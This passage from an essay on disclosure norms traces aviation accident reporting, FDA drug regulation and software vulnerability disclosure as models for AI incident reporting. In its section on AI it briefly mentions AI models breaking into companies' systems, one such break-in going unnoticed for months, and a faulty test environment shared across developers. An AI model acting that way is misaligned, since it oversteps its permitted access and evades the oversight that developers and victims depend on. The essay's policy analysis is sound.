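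The current version of Annex 13 contains much the same bargain as the American law of 1934. An inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and it does not apportion blame, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The country in charge of the inquiry must publish its final report, if possible within twelve months, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA.

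Governments do not always comply. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* describes inquiries that ended early or were passed to other organisations, so the report was late or never appeared. In response, ICAO is changing the rules, about 75 years after it first adopted them.

### Learning from near misses

All these measures applied after an accident. A system for sharing near misses came much later, also prompted by a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The pilots took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once, but the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on their chart. The plane hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

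Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it through an anonymous scheme that United had started that January. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) presents this as a failure by airlines to share information with each other. An older history, NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), adds that the FAA had heard about United's near miss. TWA had warned the FAA in 1970 that confusion over such clearances could be disastrous. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December, but cancelled it six months later.

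A disclosure norm that made airlines report near misses to the FAA would probably not have prevented the crash of Flight 514, because the FAA already knew about the problem. TWA's pilots needed to hear what United's pilots had learned, and the FAA needed to act on the warnings.

In May 1975 the FAA started a reporting scheme of its own and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to take over. NASA could not punish anyone and wanted the data for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, explains how it worked under his direction:

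1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a form describing what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip.
2. A lawyer reads it. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the names still attached.
3. An expert in that kind of flying studies the remaining reports and may telephone the sender for details.
4. The analyst removes the strip and posts it back with a date stamp, as proof that the person reported. Staff delete the names of people and companies and any aircraft numbers.
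5. NASA alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards. It stores the stripped reports in a database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

People who file reports get two kinds of protection. Since 1979 a regulation has barred the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accidents. The FAA also waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who broke a rule by mistake, reported it within ten days, and had no violation on record in the previous five years, though it can still put the violation on record. The FAA tightened this waiver in 1979 after a long argument. Reynard thinks the looser version would eventually have ended the programme. He also thinks a reporting system could survive without the waiver, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

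*NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of the system's first three months, records 1,464 reports and 130 bulletins about possible hazards. By 1996 NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching anyone's confidentiality, and by April 2026 it had handled more than 2.3 million. It has issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends on how many people choose to report.

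The reporting system also partly vindicates MacCracken, who said in 1930 that people speak more freely in confidence. His mistake was to keep the lessons secret as well as the witnesses' names. NASA publishes the lessons from the reports it receives without naming the people who submitted them.

### What the early start achieved

The 1926 law had less effect than its early date suggests. It let Bratton accuse the department of disobeying Congress, so he did not have to persuade senators from scratch that findings should be public. But it did not include the power to summon witnesses, protection from lawsuits or a description of what to publish, and the department used each omission as a reason not to publish. An early norm with those three things might have worked years sooner. One case cannot show that it would have, for reasons that the statistical studies of disclosure rules make clearer.

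Deaths alone did not bring reform either. The deaths of sixteen people in California in January 1930 changed Bingham's mind about publication, but not the law. It took the death of a celebrated coach to make the department publish, and the death of a senator did much to discredit its practice of investigating itself. Congress took a long time to legislate even after a crisis, so any plan to wait for one before legislating has to allow for a further delay.

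Flying did become very safe. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents worldwide, and puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. He wrote before January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. As with Flight 514, the regulator already had warnings of the danger. Investigators found that the FAA's own data showed more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in little more than three years.

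### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a worse case, because the manufacturer withheld information that nobody else had. The plane's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff who decided on manuals and training did not know that Boeing had extended the software to low-speed flight, where it was much more dangerous. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

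On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. They did not record in the log how they had done it. Other pilots flew the same plane the next morning, and it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS only after that crash. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA did not publish the estimate and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

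Aviation's disclosure norms were then among the strongest of any industry. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within a month of the first crash. But those norms deal mostly with what happens in flight. The regulator still relied on the company to tell it about design changes, much as readers of a system card rely on what an AI developer chooses to test and mention. The FAA's estimate resembled what AI developers call a risk report, and airlines and passengers could have used it in the three months before the second crash.

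### What carries over to AI

Plane crashes are hard to hide. The Commerce Department could conceal the cause of Rockne's crash, but not the crash itself. When an AI model breaks into a company's systems, the only trace is often in logs that the developer or the victim may not read until much later. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for months. An AI norm therefore has to cover whether developers keep logs and search them, whereas aviation's early rules could mostly assume that crashes would be noticed.

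Airlines also share an interest in public confidence, since a crash at one makes people nervous about all of them. Higgins describes how airlines, unions and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 and agreed to share safety data instead of competing on safety. He would like AI companies to do the same. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws on aviation to recommend a larger role for AI industry groups.

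AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate as airlines. The same faulty test environment affected both Meta and Anthropic, just as the same ambiguous landing approach misled both United and TWA crews. But an airline reveals little when it explains a near miss, whereas an AI developer may have to describe how it trains its models. Airlines' voluntary sharing also depends on compulsory investigation, which AI does not have. The NTSB can investigate without Boeing's agreement, but METR could investigate Anthropic's incidents only because the company agreed.

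Confidential reporting would need some redesign for AI. NASA can make a pilot anonymous because there are tens of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and removing a company's name from an account of a well-known break-in would do little to hide its identity. A scheme for individual engineers might work better, provided the law protected them. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a version for US veterans' hospitals and attributes its growth partly to a statute that shields its records from use in court.

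AI models also change faster than aircraft designs. An airliner model stays in service for decades, so a report that takes a year can still protect millions of passengers. A year after an AI incident, the developer may have retired the model involved. Findings about how the developer tests its models and what it gives them access to will stay useful for longer than findings about one model's quirks. For findings about a single model, AI investigators would have to publish provisional versions within weeks and correct them in public, as the Commerce Department did in April 1931.

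## Medicines: labels first, proof of safety and effect much later

American law on medicines also began with a disclosure rule. From 1907 a company had to tell buyers about certain ingredients, but it did not have to show that a new medicine was safe until 1938, or that it worked until 1962. Congress imposed each of these later duties within about a year of a disaster, so people often cite medicines as proof that rules come only after deaths. Correcting the standard late also took a lot of work, because after 1962 the government went back over thousands of drugs it had let through under the weaker one.

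### The label law of 1906

The U.S. Congress's *Pure food act* (1906) made sellers state on the label how much alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, chloroform, cannabis or a few other drugs a medicine contained. It banned none of them, so a company could still sell a baby's soothing syrup containing morphine if the label gave the amount.

A drug sold under a name listed in the United States Pharmacopoeia, the standard reference book for druggists, normally had to match the strength and purity given there. But a company could sell a weaker or stronger version if it plainly stated the difference on the bottle.

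Nobody had to show the government anything before selling a medicine. The Bureau of Chemistry, whose regulatory staff later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tested samples of products already on the market. If a label was wrong, the company got a hearing and the case could go to a prosecutor. The fine for a first offence of shipping a mislabelled drug across state lines was at most $200.

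The act also banned labels that were false or misleading "in any particular", and officials assumed this covered false promises of a cure. They prosecuted the seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", who, according to the indictment, knew it didn't work. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the seller. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the ban covered false statements about what a medicine contained, and perhaps about its strength and purity, but not about its effects. He pointed out that Congress had left the decision to chemists, who could judge ingredients but not medical effects. He also doubted that Congress had meant to set standards on questions on which opinions differed so widely. Three justices dissented.

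Johnson's labels for a worthless cancer treatment carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act, June 30, 1906". A weak disclosure law had allowed Johnson to print something official on the package. This is an example of how a misleading norm may be worse than none.

In August 1912, fifteen months after the ruling, Congress passed the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims about cures. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916). But the word "fraudulent" meant prosecutors had to prove intent to deceive, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless tonic was fairly safe.

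Holmes's distinction between facts and opinions resembles the one that American courts now draw when a company objects to compelled speech. The distinction had a practical basis in 1911, because doctors had no agreed way to prove that a drug worked. The British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which helped to establish the randomised trial as the standard method, came out in 1948. A law written in 1906 could hardly have required such trials, but it could require an accurate account of the ingredients, which any competent chemist could check.

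This favours starting with facts that outsiders can verify, such as those in an AI incident report, and leaving contested estimates until later. The drawback is that such facts may not tell buyers of a cancer cure whether it works, which is mainly what they want to know. General uncertainty about medicine was also a weak excuse for the claims made about Johnson's tablets. The government's lawyers argued that such cure-alls were quackery and that the claims for them could usually be shown to be false without real dispute.

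### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the safety requirement

According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the 1906 act was widely seen as obsolete by the 1930s. In 1933 the Roosevelt administration backed a replacement, known as the Tugwell bill after an official at the Department of Agriculture. The FDA supported the campaign with an exhibit of harmful but legal products, which a reporter nicknamed the American Chamber of Horrors.

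Drug makers and advertisers fought the bill for years. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* says industry and others held it up by insisting that the Federal Trade Commission, rather than the FDA, police drug advertising. Ballentine writes that the parties had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress still had not acted.

That autumn the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was saving people with streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Massengill released 240 gallons without testing it for toxicity, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018). More than 100 people died, many of them children.

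Under the label law, selling an untested poison as medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the product only because it was mislabelled, since "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. FDA staff recovered almost all of the 240 gallons, and the deaths came from the remaining six or so.

The disaster changed both the bill's contents and when it passed. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 law, the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions to prevent a similar disaster. Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. A company now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object.

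FDLI doubts that anyone can say how long the law would have taken without public pressure, or whether it would have passed at all. Since the parties had resolved most of their differences, some version might well have passed within a few years, but probably with weaker rules for drugs. Five years of debate had not taught the bill's supporters everything they needed to know, which weakens the case for discussing a norm longer in order to get it right.

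### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The 1938 law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked, but the FDA treated some useless drugs as unsafe. If a disease was deadly and a good treatment already existed, a patient who took a useless drug instead might die. For milder complaints, the agency had little choice but to allow useless drugs onto the market.

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices in his subcommittee on monopoly. An earlier government report had raised similar concerns about antibiotics, according to *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019). By 1956, three manufacturers were making 47.4 per cent of antibiotics, and between a third and a half of the price went on marketing. The hearings then revealed other problems, including drugs that did not do what their makers claimed.

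Kefauver's bill combined a requirement to prove that medicines worked with price-cutting measures that companies strongly opposed. By June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had weakened the bill considerably. The proof requirement had stalled partly because it was in the same bill as the price measures, which would have cost the industry more.

Meanwhile, the William S. Merrell Company had applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell a sedative called thalidomide in the United States. The drug was already on sale in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, thought the evidence was too thin, especially on the effects of long-term use, and refused to approve it despite heavy pressure from the company. By late 1961 health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe defects in babies' limbs. It affected thousands of children worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases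 in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without approval.

In July 1962 The Washington Post reported what Kelsey had done, and that October Congress passed a strengthened bill. The disaster had opened a policy window, a period in which legislators can adopt a rule with unusually little political difficulty, but the bill still passed without the price controls.

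The new law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this requirement would not have stopped it, and the safety requirement of 1938 had already kept it from being approved. Other parts of the law were more relevant to the case. Companies had to obtain consent from most people in drug trials and report harmful side effects promptly, and the FDA got closer control over the trials. Kefauver had written much of the bill to deal with other problems, but it won the votes to pass because of thalidomide.

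From then on, a company needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug was effective, and it needed the FDA's approval to sell it. Previously, it could sell a drug if the FDA did not object.

### Going back over the old approvals

Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA allowed 9,457 drug applications to take effect, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. Congress gave the makers two years to find evidence that their drugs worked. The FDA then hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge the evidence, and the academy set up thirty panels of six experts each. The review became known as the Drug Efficacy Study.

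The panels examined more than 16,000 claims and found that only about 12 per cent of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court said that 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence, while the FDA's history puts the share rated less than "effective" at 40 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile. After further evidence and hearings, the FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work.

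Getting them off the market took much longer than judging them:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1962 | Congress required proof of effect and gave existing drugs two years |
| 1964 | The FDA told companies to report on their approved drugs; they did not comply, and their trade association sued |
| July 1966 | The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences |
| October 1967 to April 1969 | The panels delivered 2,824 reports on about 3,700 drugs |
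| February 1972 | The FDA had still not evaluated 814 of the reports |
| August 1972 | A federal judge ruled that the court should set the FDA a deadline |
| 1984 | The FDA had completed 98 per cent of the work |
| May 2026 | The FDA issued its final decision on a group of menopause drugs |

Part of the delay came from companies' right to request a hearing before losing an old approval. In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals*, decided alongside the Hynson case, the Supreme Court said there could be 1,000 to 3,500 hearings, each probably lasting weeks. There were also thousands of copied drugs. By 1969 an estimated five identical or similar products were on sale for every drug with an application, and many of their makers had never filed one.

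In 1953, for example, the FDA let Hynson sell Lutrexin, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage and premature labour, even though it had told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims. The law at the time required proof only of safety. When Hynson later had to prove that Lutrexin worked, it sent in a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, which did not persuade the panel reviewing the drug. Hynson sued, and in 1973 the Supreme Court decided that the company had since submitted enough evidence to deserve a hearing. By then the drug had been approved for twenty years without good evidence that it worked. The same ruling allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to companies that had no proper studies to offer.

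The FDA caused some of the delay. After publicly rating drugs as less than effective, it let companies keep selling them for up to a year while they looked for better evidence. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that this broke the law because Congress had already provided a two-year grace period.

The agency also kept each panel's report secret until it had finished its own evaluation. It held one on cold remedies for three years. Doctors and patients kept buying drugs without being told that the government's own experts had judged them inadequate. The judge saw no compelling reason to withhold the remaining reports. Removing a drug requires hearings because it takes away a company's right to sell. Publishing an expert opinion is much simpler, so disclosure could have reduced the harm from the old standard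 years before the hearings ended.

The last cases have taken decades. The company Syntho asked in 2003 for a hearing on its pills combining oestrogen with a male hormone, and withdrew the request only in August 2025, according to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice on Estrogen-Androgen Fixed Combination Drug* (2026). The FDA issued its final decision against the pills in May 2026. It then postponed the effective date twice, to 4 November 2026, according to a notice carried by the regulation tracker PolicyRisk. A few other cases are still open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs involved may stay on sale until their cases close, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

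So a standard that lasted 24 years took another 22 years to correct almost completely, and the FDA has still not quite finished after more than 60 years. For AI, the slow corrections would probably be to shared tests, because developers soon retire old models.

### How journals made companies register their trials

Proving that a drug works depends on seeing all the evidence. If a company runs five trials and publishes only the one that went well, a doctor who reads the medical journals will overestimate how well the drug works. In the 1980s, researchers proposed listing every trial in a public register when it starts, before anyone knows the result.

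John Simes, a cancer researcher, made an influential case for registering clinical trials in advance in 1986. In published trials, patients with advanced ovarian cancer appeared to live longer on a combination of drugs than on a single drug. When Simes looked instead at trials that had been registered in advance, published or not, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

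In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, mainly to help patients find trials they could join. The law set no penalty for companies that didn't register their trials. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the register started slowly and many companies failed to comply, because they regarded the design of their trials as competitive information. Some companies that did register trials left out their own name or the name of the drug.

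In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. Spitzer alleged that the company had run at least five studies in children and teenagers but published only one, and that the others failed to show a benefit and suggested a higher risk of suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of its trials online.

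In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, which included The Lancet and The New England Journal of Medicine, would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it publicly. According to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004), sponsors had to register trials starting after 1 July 2005 by the time the first patients enrolled. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005.

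The editors could not fine anyone, but companies wanted their good results in famous journals, where doctors would read and trust them. A British Medical Journal editorial, quoted by Science Chronicle (2015), called missing that chance "undesirable for industry". The threat was effective because a company had to decide whether to register a trial before it knew the result, so it couldn't keep its failures off the register without also giving up the chance to publish its successes in those journals.

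Suppose, hypothetically, that a good result in a leading journal is worth $10 million to a company, and a public failure costs it $4 million. If the trial has an even chance of success, registering it beforehand is worth an expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = $3 million, compared with nothing for staying off the register and out of the journals. The company would prefer not to register only if it put the chance of success below about 29 per cent. If registration had been due after the trial ended, the company would have registered only the successes.

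The journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials put no pressure on a company that never meant to publish. It also required several leading journals to act together. If only one had refused, researchers could have sent their papers to its rivals.

The editors' first version had faults. They named ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, as the only one that met their criteria, although many trials were not eligible to use it. They admitted the oversight a month later in *Update on Trials Registration* (2004). In June 2005 the ICMJE (2005) also let each editor make exceptions for exploratory studies, because a strict rule might slow innovation, and promised to review this policy after two years. These corrections took months, while the Drug Efficacy Study took decades, because the editors did not have to hold hearings and no company had a right to be published.

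In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski drew on GlaxoSmithKline's online summaries to analyse 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone. They reported that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher among patients taking it. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions from 2013 after a re-evaluation of a large trial. Disclosure had let outsiders raise a warning that was worth investigating, even though the later evidence was more reassuring.

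Later in 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage. It also required companies to post summary results for approved products, generally within a year of a trial's end, and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. The statistical studies examine how well companies have obeyed.

The journals were less suited to enforcing the publication of results, because their interest in being first with a finding conflicted with fuller disclosure. The ICMJE's 2007 *Update on Trials Registration* favoured posting a short abstract if a trial was still unpublished 24 months after data collection ended. But it warned researchers that editors might treat anything more detailed as prior publication and reject a later paper on the trial.

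### Do rules come only after bodies?

The FDA has encouraged this view in its histories. According to one account of the 1938 law, this was neither the first nor the last time a public health bill reached a president only after a therapeutic disaster. The laws of 1938 and 1962 support the claim if it is about timing, since both grew out of bills that legislators had already been debating for years. Most of the harm from thalidomide occurred abroad, so in 1962 Americans were responding largely to injuries in other countries and a narrow escape of their own.

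The disclosure rules fit the claim less well. The 1906 act followed a long press campaign against patent medicines and filthy food, rather than a single disaster like the one in 1937. The Sherley Amendment followed a lost court case. The 1997 law was mostly a service for patients. The editors acted after a scandal over hidden data, though the scandal had force because people feared that children had been harmed. In this small sample, lesser shocks were enough to bring about disclosure rules, but it took a disaster to make companies prove a drug was safe or effective before selling it. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI disclosure rules before a catastrophe, but the 1906 and 1997 laws were both weak, so early AI rules may be weak too.

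Congress was able to tighten drug law so effectively because it had a permanent agency to build on, not because people had died. When the elixir began killing people, the FDA already had inspectors who could find the bottles, and an FDA employee later held up the approval of thalidomide. The agency's staff also knew where the existing law fell short and could tell Congress when it was ready to listen.

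The other advantage was that, after 1938, a new drug needed clearance before anyone could sell it. The 1962 law kept that requirement and made companies show that their drugs were effective. The FDA could also apply the new test to earlier drugs like Lutrexin, because their makers had applications on file that it could withdraw. An exemption spared some older drugs that had never needed an application. The 1938 law's weak standard was hard to correct, but its clearance requirement made correction possible. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, the law turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

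The editors had similar leverage over companies because they decided what to publish. Congress had no such leverage in 1997, and many companies ignored it. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, so no editor can reject the cards. To gain similar leverage, someone else would have to be able to withhold something developers need, such as a government contract, an insurance policy or a licence to operate.

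An agency with this much discretion can also relax its standards. In 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one clinical trial instead of two would normally be enough for a new drug, according to AskAPatient's *Estradiol and Testosterone Recalls*. Two former commissioners supported the change, and one noted that more than half of approvals already rested on a single trial. Other former officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

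## Software: insecure foundations and the disclosure of flaws

The internet is the usual example of a missed chance to act early. In the 1970s engineers designed its protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, for a small group of universities, laboratories and military sites whose staff mostly trusted one another. The protocols did not verify who had sent a message or hide its contents from the machines that relayed it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the United States missed a policy window to secure the network, after which the flaws were effectively "locked in".

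### Could anyone have secured the early internet?

In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, an engineer working on the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, warned in a memo that many passwords were easy to guess and that too many people could dial in. Two high school students in Los Angeles had already got hold of the master password to one machine. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and blamed badly organised operating systems. Few computers were networked at the time, so the article was a warning about computers in general.

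On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. He apparently wanted to count the computers on the internet. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case administrators had faked the answer. Copies piled up until machines stalled. Within a day the worm had reached 5 to 10 per cent of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet.

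The Morris worm got in through a test feature that suppliers had left switched on in a mail program, a programming error in a directory program, guessable passwords, and machines set up to trust each other. More secure protocols would not have stopped it. Even if the internet had encrypted every message, the worm would still have been delivered. Basic rules, such as switching off test features and rejecting obvious passwords, would have helped more and were feasible in the 1970s. A 1979 study co-written by Morris's father, a computer scientist, found that 86 per cent of 3,289 passwords were easy to guess.

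Encryption was a harder problem. In 1976, researchers first published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The hardware was expensive, and the US government treated strong encryption as a military technology. Vint Cerf, who helped design the protocols, worked on a secure version with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, but that version was classified. Any rule requiring encryption would have had to come from the same government that was restricting it.

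The Defense Department could easily have enforced security requirements on the ARPANET. It ordered every machine on the network to switch to the internet's present protocols by 1 January 1983 and cut off those that did not. It could have required better passwords in the same way with little effect on the network's growth, though compulsory encryption might have slowed it. OSI, a more elaborate set of protocols that several governments backed in the 1980s, lost to the internet's partly because the internet's were simpler, free and already working.

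"Locked in" is also too strong. In the mid-1990s the browser company Netscape added encryption on top of the existing protocols, and most web traffic now uses it. A website and a browser can adopt it without anyone else changing. Flaws have lasted longer where the fix requires everybody to change at once. Networks still partly rely on each other's unverified claims about which addresses they serve, and in February 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan took the site offline around the world for about two hours.

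The cost of the missed chance is uncertain too. Bommasani and colleagues put it at millions of dollars a year, but also cite consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be more than $250 billion even at the low end. Neither figure isolates the losses that better protocols could have prevented. The internet is a fair example of precautions that people neglected while they were easy to impose, but weaker evidence that a government could have written the right security standard in 1976.

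### How norms for disclosing flaws formed

The worm did lead to a disclosure norm. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw could tell CERT, which told the software's vendor and kept the details secret until there was a patch. CERT had no power to punish vendors and at first set no deadline, so they acted when it suited them. Meanwhile, users went on running software that someone already knew to be unsafe.

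In November 1993 a programmer named Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people could post full details of software flaws, often with code to exploit them. Vendors had to hurry because customers and attackers were reading the same posts. Much of the risk still fell on users, who might have to wait for a patch while attackers already had instructions. But an administrator who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the affected program.

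By 2000 both sides were looking for rules. A researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply to a report. That October CERT began publishing flaws 45 days after it received them, whether or not a patch existed. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, blamed researchers for publishing detailed instructions for exploiting flaws and called the practice "information anarchy". Defenders of full disclosure, such as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, replied that vendors had ignored private reports for years and fixed flaws only when shamed.

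Code Red does not settle the argument. Microsoft had released a patch about a month before the worm spread, on the same day that the flaw's finders published their description, so the victims were people who had not installed the patch. Keeping the description secret for longer might have slowed the worm's author, but attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing the software before and after a patch.

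Most researchers eventually settled on telling the vendor privately and publishing later. Vendors wanted publication to wait until they had a patch, while researchers wanted a fixed deadline. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days and then published automatically. In January 2015 Microsoft asked the team to withhold details of a Windows flaw until a scheduled patch. Project Zero published them two days before the patch, leaving Windows users at risk in the meantime. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a patch.

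Vendors took the deadline seriously because Google had shown that it would enforce it even against a company as large as Microsoft. A lone researcher was easier to intimidate. In 2005, for example, Cisco went to court to stop Michael Lynn from repeating a conference talk about a flaw in its routers. The norm therefore owed a good deal to one rich company that could risk angering others.

In July 2025, Google introduced a trial policy to address another delay: phone and computer manufacturers may take months to pass a component maker's fix on to users. Within a week of reporting a flaw, Google publicly states which vendor and product it affects, when it made the report, and when the 90 days end, but gives no technical details. Manufacturers can prepare for the patch and customers can ask about it, while attackers learn only roughly where to look.

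The European Union turned part of this practice into law. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers bear the cost and face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The reporting duty also covers older products, though most of the act's design requirements will cover only products sold from December 2027.

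Manufacturers send the reports to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public, but they must also warn affected users. In 2023 dozens of security experts objected to a draft of the rule because it would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or use. Their fear was reasonable, since the NSA had secretly used a Windows flaw for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tools in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many hospitals had not installed it.

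Counting from Bugtraq, it took 21 years to arrive at a widely respected deadline and 33 to arrive at a legal duty. (Laws that make companies notify people whose data they have lost came sooner, but they deal with break-ins rather than flaws.)

### A weak norm that lasted

Software licences have changed much less. They typically state that the software comes "as is" and that the seller will pay little or nothing if it fails. In 1993 the construction company M. A. Mortenson used a program made by Timberline to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington state enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's compensation to the price of the program.

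Disclaimers like this persist because few buyers read them, and a vendor that offered a real guarantee would take on costs that its rivals avoid. Developers of free software also have a decent reason to use them. The foundation behind the programming language PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, and could not compensate the owners of most of the world's websites.

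Legal protection has a mixed effect on disclosure. A vendor that cannot lose a lawsuit has less reason to write software carefully, which is why researchers had to rely on embarrassing vendors. But it also has less reason to hide a flaw once someone finds it. A 1934 bargain in American aviation kept official accident findings out of court in return for publishing them. Software companies got their legal protection without having to publish anything.

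*Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), suggests that voluntary standards may have more legal force than companies assume. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly hold a software company liable for failing to handle reports of flaws and patch promptly, even if most companies fail to do so. This would mostly help people who never accepted the software's licence, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

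A 2024 European directive bars software makers from using a contract to escape liability for injuries, damaged property or destroyed personal data. It applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and exempts free software developed outside any business. The liability disclaimer has been standard for about four decades, while researchers have revised their disclosure deadlines every few years. One difference is that a researcher could adopt a new deadline without the agreement that a customer would need to change a licence.

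### The PHP leak of October 2026

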